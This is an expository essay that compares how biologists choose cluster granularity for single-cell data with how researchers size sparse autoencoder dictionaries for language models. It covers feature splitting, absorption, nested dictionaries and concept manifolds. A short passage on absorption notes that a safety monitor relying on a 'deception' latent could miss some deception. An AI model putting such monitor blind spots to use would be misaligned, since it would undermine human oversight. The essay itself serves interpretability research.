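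### What the resolution setting does

The most widely used clustering methods, Louvain and its successor Leiden, start from the graph that links each cell to its most similar neighbours. Both look for the grouping with the highest modularity, a score that compares the links inside each group with the number expected by chance. If the graph has M links in total, the score is

Q = Σ [ e/M − γ(d/2M)² ],

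where the sum runs over the groups, e is the number of links inside a group, and d is the sum of the link counts of its cells. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The squared term is roughly the share that would lie there if someone rewired the graph at random while leaving each cell with the same number of links. The resolution, γ (gamma), sets how heavily this chance share counts against the group. Large groups have large chance shares, so raising γ favours small ones.

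Louvain begins with every cell in its own group. The software visits the cells one at a time and moves each into the neighbouring group where the move raises Q the most, until no move raises Q further. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process, so whole groups can merge. Leiden adds a step that breaks up badly connected groups before they merge, because Louvain sometimes groups cells that have no path of links between them inside the group. Neither method is certain to find the best grouping, since there are far too many possible groupings to check.

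The six intestinal cells from the earlier example formed two triangles, A-B-C (goblet cells) and D-E-F (Paneth cells). Suppose the graph also has a link between C and E, the most similar pair from different triangles. It now has seven links. If all six cells form one group, every link is inside it and

Q = 1 − γ.

If the triangles are separate groups, each contains three of the seven links, and its cells account for half of the total link count, so

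Q = 2 × (3/7 − γ/4) = 6/7 − γ/2.

Two groups score higher than one when γ is above 2/7. Splitting further raises the score once γ is above 7/3. Removing C from its triangle lowers the score by 2/7, because two links are no longer inside a group, and raises it by 6γ/49, because less is subtracted for chance shares. Removing E has the same effect.

| Resolution γ | Best grouping | Number of groups |
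|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 (about 0.29) | All six cells together | 1 |
| 2/7 to 7/3 (about 2.33) | A-B-C and D-E-F | 2 |
| 7/3 to 7/2 | A-B, C, E and D-F | 4 |
| Above 7/2 | Every cell alone | 6 |

The data are the same in every row, and only the setting has changed.

The best grouping of these six cells also depends on cells that have no links to them. Adding cells from another tissue, linked only to each other, increases M. Merging the two triangles raises the score whenever M is greater than 24.5γ. At γ = 1, the best grouping keeps the triangles separate when the graph has only the original seven links, but merges them once it has 25 or more. Network scientists call this the resolution limit. It is a particular problem for rare cell types because a setting that suits the common types can be too coarse for the rare ones. Sant and colleagues note that Louvain and Leiden often work best when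 the groups are of similar size, whereas some cell types are orders of magnitude more common than others.

In real tissue, the resolution setting matters much more for fine divisions than for broad ones. Yousef, Simone and colleagues (2026), who developed scClustBench, a pipeline for checking whether clusters are reproducible, clustered 56,279 mouse retina cells. Raising the resolution from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the number of clusters from 20 to 41. They labelled each cluster with the most common of eight major cell types among its cells, and at every resolution at least 99.97% of the cells kept their original label. This was a fairly easy test because the original labels also came from a Louvain clustering of the same cells. Still, an analyst who only wanted to separate rods from cones could have used any setting in that range.

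### Choosing a level by its stability

One informal way to choose a resolution is to cluster the cells at several settings and draw the results as a tree, with the coarsest clustering at the top and branches showing where the cells go at each finer level. The modularity score doesn't require the levels to nest. If nearly all of a new cluster's cells come from one parent, the software has subdivided an existing group. If they come from several parents, the software has reshuffled the cells, and the analyst may have divided them too finely.

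Analysts can also repeat the clustering on random subsets of the cells and measure how closely the new clusters match the originals. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of cells that two clusters share divided by the total number found in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical clusters and 0 for clusters with no cells in common.

Yousef and colleagues found that a cluster can pass this test only because of a quirk in the compressed space where the software compares cells, since resampling leaves that space unchanged. They therefore made the space with a neural network called scDHA, trained the network five times from different random starting values, and clustered the cells again each time. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance, and required an average of at least 0.8.

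Bipolar cells, which carry signals from the eye's light receptors, have about 15 known subtypes. With 16 clusters, agreement across the five retrained networks reached 0.95, although one cluster had a Jaccard index of just 0.39 under resampling. Rods, the receptors for dim light, have no established subtypes, but the software could divide them into three clusters with Jaccard indices of at least 0.84. Agreement across the retrained networks was only 0.74 for the rods, and the size of the smallest cluster ranged from 3,760 to 5,515 cells. Nearly half of that cluster's top 50 marker genes were for ribosomal proteins, which often vary for technical reasons. An analyst who relied on resampling alone could have kept the doubtful rod clusters and rejected a bipolar clustering that independent training runs reproduce.

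Retraining doesn't determine the number of clusters either. Yousef and colleagues repeated the bipolar analysis with three other ways to make the compressed space. All three supported subtypes, but the team's rule selected 13 clusters for one and two or three for the others. The result for rods was also less clear than the 0.74 suggests, because four of five training runs of another network, scVI, found the same three-way split. Of the clusters they examined in that split, the smaller had 2.7 times as many RNA copies per cell, which suggests a difference in how well the chemistry worked. A split can therefore be reproducible and still have a technical cause.

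### Testing a split against chance

Statisticians can judge a split more directly by comparing it with what a single population would produce by chance. Finding marker genes for the two groups is not enough to justify the split, because the analyst used the same genes to form the groups. Ramseier, Navia and colleagues try to correct this circularity in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*.

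Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023) developed one such test, sc-SHC, in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*. It starts with all the cells in one group and tries to divide them. At each step, the software fits a statistical model that treats the cells as one population, simulates new cells from that model, and divides the simulated cells too. It keeps the real cells together unless their split is clearer than the simulated splits usually are. Sant and colleagues see a weakness in this top-down approach because differences between small groups can be hard to detect within a large and varied mixture.

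Their own method, CHOIR, deliberately divides the cells too far and then merges them. It builds a tree of groups by clustering at higher and higher resolutions, selecting a new set of informative genes within each major branch, until even clearly separated neighbours fail the test it uses for merging. Then it works back up the tree, training random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees that vote, to tell each pair of neighbouring groups apart. It also trains classifiers on the same cells with their group labels shuffled. If the classifiers do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, CHOIR merges the two groups.

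A split may pass CHOIR's test against shuffled labels more easily than sc-SHC's test against simulated splits. Shuffling produces two groups with no real difference between them, whereas a clustering method finds the largest differences it can, even in noise. This did not seem to be a problem for CHOIR in practice. Sant and colleagues ran it and 14 other methods on 25 simulated datasets that each contained a single population. Only CHOIR, sc-SHC and SC3 consistently left the cells in one group, and five of the others always returned at least two. In simulations with 5, 10 or 20 populations, sc-SHC and SC3 sometimes merged distinct populations.

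Sant and colleagues also compared methods on real data for which they had outside evidence of the right grouping. In a mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, cells from different lines should never share a group, and CHOIR was the only one of six methods to separate all 190. In another test, they clustered 159,827 human blood cells by RNA and checked whether neighbouring groups also differed in their surface proteins, which had been measured with 228 antibodies. CHOIR found the most groups of any method for which every pair they checked differed in its proteins. Some settings of other methods gave more groups, but at least one pair then showed no protein difference. This is weaker evidence than the cell lines, because two real types could differ only in proteins that were not measured.

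Some alternatives leave more of the choice to the analyst. Balderson, Piper and colleagues (2023), in *Cytocipher determines significantly different populations of cells in single-cell RNA-seq data*, also developed a test for significant clusters. According to Sant and colleagues, it merges Louvain or Leiden clusters that the user supplies, so it can't recover a distinction missed at the user's chosen resolution.

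Even a significant split may not separate two cell types. CHOIR divided two of the cancer cell lines, one from melanoma and one from breast cancer, into two groups each. Sant and colleagues found the same groups in larger independent datasets, so the groups were real, but in each line they separated dividing cells from non-dividing ones. The number of significant groups also depends on the amount of data, since more cells and deeper sequencing make smaller differences detectable.

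### Publishing several levels at once

Large atlases often group cells at several levels of detail. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, the Allen Institute's 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, arranges about four million cells at four nested levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Either 34 or 5,322 could therefore be a reasonable count of the cell types in a mouse brain. Users can choose the level they need, and a study that uses only broad classes can still be compared with one that uses the finest clusters, as long as both follow the same hierarchy.

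The researchers manually adjusted the class, subclass or supertype that the algorithm had assigned to a small fraction of the clusters before settling on the final tree. They also grouped the classes into seven "neighbourhoods" for studying related cells together. They left the neighbourhoods out of the hierarchy because they overlap and don't strictly follow the measured distances between types. Each type in a strict tree has exactly one parent, so some groupings that are useful to biologists don't fit.

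Levels also help to combine datasets that different laboratories have labelled in different amounts of detail. The Human Lung Cell Atlas combined 14 datasets into a hierarchy of five levels, and its makers had to reconcile the labels by hand. *Single-cell reference mapping to construct and extend cell-type hierarchies* (Michielsen, Lotfollahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced treeArches, a method that automates much of this work. It trains a classifier on each dataset's labels and applies it to another dataset's cells. If one laboratory's "CD4 T cells" and "CD8 T cells" both match another's "T cells", the method makes them subtypes of "T cells". A cell that is too different from everything in the tree can become a new entry.

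Michielsen and colleagues tested treeArches on blood and bone marrow data after deliberately making some of the labels coarser. It correctly placed 16 of the 17 cell types from two datasets under the broader types of a third, and the exception seems to have been a labelling error in the original data. When they added a fourth dataset, however, some types that should have matched exactly became subtypes of existing ones. In one case, 85 genes were more active in the cells left out of the supposed subtype. Many of these genes are connected with cell division, so the extra level probably separated cells in different states. In three other cases, the researchers found almost no difference in gene activity. A branch in a hierarchy can therefore reflect a distinct cell type, a temporary state or almost no difference between cells.

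### The count depends on what biologists measure

The evidence so far comes mainly from RNA, but biologists can also compare cells by their DNA. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA sequence, but they differ in where small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to it (DNA methylation) and in how the DNA folds inside the nucleus. *Human body single-cell atlas of 3D genome organization and DNA methylation*, published in *Science* on July 23, 2026, is the first atlas to map both across the human body. The researchers sorted 86,689 cells from 16 tissues into 35 major types and 206 subtypes, according to the Salk Institute's *Two ways to read a genome* (2026).

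In their preprint *Human Body Single-Cell Atlas of 3D Genome Organization and DNA Methylation*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) defined the major cell types by combining measurements of DNA methylation and genome folding. For the subtypes, they clustered the cells by methylation, by folding and by both together, and also drew on existing data about RNA and about which parts of the DNA are accessible. The 206 subtypes therefore combine several groupings.

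An atlas of the whole human body has 35 major types and an atlas of the mouse brain has 34 classes, but these similar counts are not evidence that the two are about equally diverse. The projects had different purposes, used different measurements and covered very different numbers of cells. Even atlases that use the same kinds of measurement can differ a great deal. *Single-cell DNA methylation and 3D genome architecture in the human brain* reports 188 cell types in 517,000 cells from 46 regions, while an atlas of the ageing mouse brain that the Salk Institute (2026) described in March has 36 cell types from eight regions.

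Zhou and colleagues measured methylation and folding in the same cells, which allowed a cleaner comparison. They clustered the cells of each major type once by methylation and once by folding. The two groupings agreed well for neurons and for the cells that line blood vessels, but little or not at all for some other types.

Skeletal muscle was one of the tissues where the two measurements disagreed most. Both separated muscle stem cells from slow and fast muscle fibres, but they often placed the same cell in different groups. The folding data formed three distinct clusters, while the methylation data were spread along a continuous range. Many cells had the folding pattern of mature muscle and the methylation pattern of stem cells, but very few had the reverse. The researchers think these cells were still maturing, and that folding changes before methylation does. If they are right, neither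 grouping is a mistake, and there is no useful answer to whether such a cell is "really" a stem cell or a muscle fibre.

### When there is no gap to cut

As an unspecialised cell becomes specialised, a process called differentiation, it often passes through many intermediate stages. A tissue sample can contain cells at all of these stages, with no gap between types. Domcke and Shendure object that clustering divides these cells into separate groups anyway.

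The modularity formula shows how arbitrary those borders can be. Imagine 100 cells spread evenly around the cell cycle, the repeating series of stages through which a cell grows and divides. Each cell has links only to the one just ahead of it and the one just behind, so the graph is a ring with 100 links. If the software cuts the ring into g equal groups, the score is

Q = 1 − g/100 − γ/g.

At γ = 1, the highest-scoring division of the ring is ten groups of ten cells, and at γ = 4 it is 20 groups of five. Moving every boundary along by one cell leaves the score unchanged, so at γ = 1 there are ten equally good ways to make the ten groups. The ring has no natural divisions, yet it scores 0.8 at γ = 1, while the two triangles in the earlier example score only about 0.36, even though they are much better candidates for real groups.

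A significance test would not necessarily help. Cells on opposite sides of the ring use different genes, so a test could correctly reject the idea that they come from one uniform population, but that would not show there is a boundary between them. Sant and colleagues accept that even good clusters are "proxies for the highly continuous landscape of real biological features" and suggest combining clustering with methods that trace developmental paths.

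*Sincell*, a 2015 software package, is an early example of such a method. It orders cells along a process and estimates whether the order is more reliable than random variation would produce. Lähnemann and colleagues recommend PAGA, which groups cells but also connects the groups, so that a path through them can represent development. A user can zoom in until the groups are replaced by intermediate states. The groups are still useful for describing where a cell is along the path, even though the path continues between them.

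An atlas can keep distinct cell types and still allow for cells in between. Bojović, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Sketching T cell atlases in the single‐cell era*, describe cell types as attractor states, meaning conditions that a cell tends to settle into, as a ball settles into a valley. On this account, an in-between cell is still moving towards one of these states. But a single sample shows only the state each cell is in at that moment, so a state shared by many cells could be an attractor or one that cells pass through slowly. Bojović and colleagues also warn that T cells change their RNA so readily that their states are hard to separate by RNA alone, and they recommend adding other measurements.

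### Consequences for the three views

The retinal data fit the inventory view best. The eight major cell types barely changed with the resolution, the bipolar subtypes appeared with every method of analysis, and most of the proposed rod subtypes did not hold up. This suggests that the best level of detail, if there is one, differs between parts of the catalogue, so no single value of γ could produce the right list. The inventory view also predicts that the count will eventually level off, but none of these atlases shows this. Sant and colleagues expect the number of genuine cell states to rise as datasets become larger and more varied. Some of that growth would come from tissues and diseases that nobody has sampled yet, as one would expect with any unfinished inventory.

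The convention view explains more of the disagreements over fine detail. The number of bipolar clusters depended on the method, and the Allen atlas is useful because its users can pick a level. But the data still rule out many divisions, even though they don't single out one. A grouping that mixed different cancer cell lines would be wrong for almost any purpose, and so would one that treated technical noise as a new kind of rod.

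Muscle is the best evidence here against treating cell types as a list. The disagreement between folding and methylation contains information about which cells are changing and in what order, and a catalogue with one label per cell would discard it. Jingtian Zhou, one of the atlas's lead researchers, told the Salk Institute that such mismatches could help identify which cell populations are turning into one another in adult tissues and in disease. The two measurements mostly agree for neurons in the same atlas, so a single label loses much less information about them.

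## How finely to divide a model's concepts

A biologist clustering cells has one main setting for the level of detail, but a researcher training an SAE has two, the dictionary size and the sparsity (L0). Many recent designs let the researcher set both directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the K strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

With more latents, an SAE can make finer distinctions. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters in such strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. This is called feature splitting, and it looks much like raising the clustering resolution. But Leask and colleagues found that extra latents do more than split existing ones, so a small dictionary is only partly a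 coarse version of a large one.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already captured that information, which is now counted twice, and they call the added latent a reconstruction latent.

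They applied stitching to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, each twice as large as the one before, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they predicted the outcome from the cosine similarity between latents' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, adding a latent from the larger SAE usually reduced the error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so they used 0.7 as the cut-off. They used 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs. They chose both values by looking at the data, so the line between "new" and "already there" is partly a matter of judgement.

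By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel, and adding them to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them represents the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it above about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was much higher than usual on text where this latent was active, which suggests that it lacked even a broader latent that covered the phrase.

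Reconstruction latents from the larger SAE have to replace their counterparts in the smaller one. Some of these swaps replaced one broad latent with several narrow ones, as in ordinary splitting. In others, a single latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, so the larger SAE seemed to have merged concepts. Leask and colleagues expected such merging from the coloured-shapes example, where the sparsity penalty favours nine combined latents, such as "blue square", over six separate ones for colours and shapes.

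The squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest of the eight GPT-2 dictionaries to 1.14 with the largest. The first doubling in size reduced it by 0.50 and the last by only 0.07, with no sudden change between them. Smith had suggested that an abrupt change might mark the size of the true list, if there is one. Either that list has more than 98,304 entries or the error doesn't indicate its size.

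### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain merged concepts, it should be possible to separate them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. They trained it to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents."

A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. As a check, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained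 directly on GPT-2's activations, so they are not just an artifact of the second round of training.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. This is reasonable, but the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the latents' directions, explained only 55% of the variance in those directions. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy, because the other four options were random latents. A model could have an atomic Einstein concept whose direction lies near those for physics and Germany because the subjects are related, so being able to write a direction as a sum doesn't show that the model computes it that way.

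### When a broad latent develops holes

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse problem than splitting, which at least leaves entries that mean what they seem to mean. In a Gemma Scope SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which represents "short", is active instead.

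The direction of latent 1085 contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does. But on "short", latent 1085 is about five times as strong, so it contributes roughly the same amount of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from its direction, switching it off no longer had much effect. The narrow latent had taken over part of the broad latent's function, which they call feature absorption.

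The sparsity penalty causes this too. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with a latent for each reconstructs the word as

x = 1 × s + 1 × w,

with a penalty of 2. If the second latent turns to point along s + w, it can do the whole job alone at strength √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41. "Short" always starts with S, so the tilted latent never gives a wrong answer. The blue-square latent needed extra room in the dictionary, but this one doesn't, because "short" already had a latent. In a toy experiment with four artificial features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. It showed absorption as soon as one of them could occur only together with another. Having exactly the right dictionary size is therefore no protection.

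Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in hundreds of SAEs and found it in every one, more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. They counted a case only when the broad latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly had the largest effect, so they probably missed some. In a safety catalogue, a latent labelled "deception" might not activate on some kinds of deception because narrower latents activate instead. A monitor that relied on it would miss those cases even though the catalogue has an entry for deception.

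### Nested dictionaries

A cell atlas with nested levels avoids such holes because every cell has a label at every level. In the Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas, a cell in one of the finest clusters still belongs to a broad class. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, build something similar into the training of an SAE. They name it after Russian nesting dolls because it contains smaller SAEs inside larger ones. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each had to work as a dictionary on their own. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is the sum of five reconstruction errors:

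L = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²,

where each x̂ uses only that many latents, counted from the start of the list.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", because a new latent for that name had absorbed it. Suppose that in a Matryoshka SAE the female-words latent comes early in the list and the Lily latent late. If the early latent did not activate on "Lily", the smaller dictionaries would have no other way to represent the name, and their errors would rise. So the broad latent stays active on "Lily", and the late latent only has to add what is specific to the name.

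Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with several standard designs. These are the results against BatchTopK, which has the same rule for choosing active latents but a single level, when about 40 latents were active at a time:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

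Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating single concepts, so removing one concept's latents did less damage to others. On most tests, their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. However, their reconstruction was slightly poorer, and they took about 50% longer to train.

A Matryoshka SAE is the closest counterpart to publishing an atlas at several levels. Each cluster in the mouse brain atlas has a named parent, but the levels in a Matryoshka SAE are blocks in a list, whose sizes the researchers chose, and nothing records that the Lily latent belongs under female words. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn the hierarchy as well. It measures absorption and splitting with the same first-letter tests, so much of the evidence on this problem comes from spelling, which may not be typical of the concepts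 people care about.

### Too few active latents

The comparison in the table allowed about 40 active latents, which may be too few for this model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct number of active latents and that most researchers set the number too low.

One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct and others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88, so researchers comparing the two by reconstruction would have rejected the correct one.

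The earlier example of French and dogs shows how this happens. Suppose French is the direction (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), and texts about French alone, dogs alone and both together are equally common. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time.

| Text | Activation | Error with the true directions | Error with the dogs latent tilted to (0.53, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
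| Dogs only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Tilting the dogs latent towards French cuts the average error by more than half, so training will tilt it that way. The latent then adds some French to texts that contain dogs but no French. When two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent for one subtracts some of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry, for example, could end up containing a negative amount of Harry Potter.

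Mixed latents overlap more, so the average similarity between latents should be lowest near the right L0. In the artificial data, it was lowest at exactly 11. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, the similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that point also helped simple classifiers the most in detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and those that Leask and colleagues studied had an L0 between 35 and 44. GPT-2 Small may need fewer active latents than these newer models, but the low L0 could have caused some of the merging they saw.

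The method is better at ruling out values than at picking one, because the similarity sometimes stays low over a wide range. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. Biologists have the same trouble with clustering resolution, which can be too coarse for rare cell types but not for common ones.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

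Some concepts form a curve or surface in the model's activations, rather than the single direction assumed so far. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that in Llama 3.1 8B the days of the week form a loop and colours form a curved surface. The model's representations of years, ages and temperatures also vary smoothly. When the researchers moved activations gradually between neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model uses these shapes.

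An SAE can cover a curve only by using many straight directions. In the simplest case, a circle of radius 1 with latents spaced evenly around it and only the nearest one active, the average squared error is 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. There is no natural stopping point, just as there was none for the ring of dividing cells in the previous section.

Dividing one concept finely could also keep others out of the catalogue. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a way of allocating latents among concepts. A concept that is simply present or absent needs only one latent, but one that varies along a curve or surface can keep using more. If such a concept is common enough, covering it more finely may reduce the loss more than giving a rare concept its first latent.

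The outcome depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the i-th most common concept be proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the error on each curved concept fall as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For instance, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary 10,000 times larger finds only 1,000 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single curved concept and many ordinary ones, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts.

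Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this. On the simple circle, each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding more soon brings little benefit. The danger is greater for shapes with more dimensions. Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points varied in their distance from the centre, their SAEs stopped using more latents on the shape early. They don't know whether the curved concepts in real models vary in the same way. If those concepts do, they may not be a problem for larger dictionaries.

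Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that all of them tended to scatter each shape across more latents than it has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others tracked the decade. Each latent makes sense only with the rest of its group. To find such groups automatically, the researchers looked at which latents tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, and revealed one they had not known about, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They warn that the method is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

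Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work, which is a problem for stitching. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62. With a cut-off of 0.7, "Thursday" would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had the other six days. Some latents counted as novel may therefore belong to a shape that the smaller SAE had already partly covered.

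The shape of a model's activations may also limit how much a larger dictionary helps. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied from layer to layer, and measurements of the activations' shape predicted it better than the layer's depth did. In artificial data where they could vary one property at a time, the number of dimensions determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size.

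### A new argument for a fixed list

Most results so far count against finding a single correct dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for one in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M sufficiently distinct ones, and that all combinations of K directions occur, in varied enough proportions. They prove that no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K directions at a time, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K.

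The coloured shapes seem to be a counterexample only because blue and square always have the same strength, which lets the nine-latent dictionary use one latent where the true one needs two. If a text could be blue with strength 2 and square with strength 1, the blue-square latent alone would leave a squared error of at least 0.5. So the disagreement with Leask and colleagues depends partly on whether a model's concepts vary independently. Some clearly don't, as "short" and "starts with S" show, and Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for broad concepts that are present whenever a narrower one is.

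Their theory predicts that an SAE with the right sparsity finds the most common concepts first and keeps them as its dictionary grows. It also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its narrower versions. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of around 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. For word prefixes, places and species, the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering every level of the hierarchy, and some broad latents disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

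Chanin and colleagues saw the opposite, with absorption in their SAEs getting worse between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The two studies used different models and sparsity settings, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same SAEs. The 70% also amounts to only about 2,900 latents, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, and it doesn't show whether the other 98% would persist if the dictionary grew further.

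### The missing significance test

Biologists can test whether a split between two clusters is clearer than chance would produce. No published test appears to do this for a split between latents. Researchers instead choose cut-offs by eye, such as the 0.7 and 0.4 used in stitching. Chanin and colleagues count a first-letter concept as split if giving a classifier one more latent raises its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by more than 0.03. This criterion works only for concepts that somebody has already labelled.

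*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) offers the closest thing to a test. It uses knockoffs, a statistical method that biologists have also used to avoid dividing cells into too many clusters. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the latents that keep the correlations between them but carry no extra information about the labels. A latent passes if it is sufficiently more useful than its copy for predicting the labels. Of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small research model, 129 passed for predicting whether a film review was positive, with the expected share of false discoveries held to 10%. Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the rest as noise or spurious correlations, because a latent for dates could be real and have no bearing on whether a reviewer liked a film.

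Other work supplies parts of a test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selects latents using one set of texts, then compares them on another set with control latents that are active about as often. This avoids the circularity of finding and confirming a latent on the same data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial activations with 3,200 known features to check whether whole dictionaries outperform random ones.

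For a true counterpart to the cluster tests, researchers might simulate activations in which a broad concept is one undivided direction, train small and large SAEs on them, and count how often the concept's latent splits anyway. They would then check whether the split in real activations is any clearer than the simulated ones. This would take a lot of compute, because each simulation requires training more SAEs. Like the tests for cells, it could also pass a split that marks no natural boundary. Weekdays, for example, lie on a loop with no natural place to cut, but a split among them could pass because a loop is not one undivided direction.

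### What each view can still claim

Larger dictionaries can no longer be expected to find the true list of concepts by themselves, because the training loss rewards merged and absorbed concepts. If Peng and colleagues are right, a narrower version of the inventory view still holds, in which any well-tuned dictionary will find a core of common concepts. That core would help describe what a model mostly does, but it would help much less in showing that a model lacks some dangerous concept, which is likely to be rare and so among the last to get a latent.

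When Leask and colleagues used single SAE latents to detect properties such as a text's language or a review's sentiment, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset, which fits the convention view. But a researcher can't choose just any dictionary, because one with too few active latents produces entries that match nothing in the data and would be a bad choice for almost any task.

The best evidence against listing concepts comes from those that a model represents as curves. Seven separate entries for the weekdays don't record that Monday comes after Sunday, although the model's activations reflect that order. Bhalla and colleagues propose treating the whole loop as one unit. A catalogue of loops and surfaces would still be a list, with fewer and more complicated entries.

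## Combining cell data from many laboratories

If cell types are real units, as the inventory view holds, different laboratories should find the same ones in the same tissue. But data from two laboratories rarely match at first, because the counts also reflect how each laboratory handled its cells. Atlas builders therefore integrate the datasets by combining them into one space while removing batch effects, the differences caused by how or where the data were produced. A method strong enough to make laboratories agree can also hide real differences between their samples, so agreement in an atlas is limited evidence that the cell types are real.

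### Differences that look like biology

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, trace batch effects to reagents, protocols, sequencing depth and sampling times, among other factors. Some laboratories sequence whole cells, while others sequence only the nuclei, which lack mitochondrial RNA. As Bojović and colleagues explain, breaking tissue into loose cells also triggers stress genes, a problem that working with nuclei avoids. Quality control adds further differences. Some T cells carry both CD4 and CD8, surface proteins that usually mark two separate subtypes. A laboratory may discard these cells as doublets (two cells mistakenly read as one), and an atlas that reuses its processed data can't recover them.

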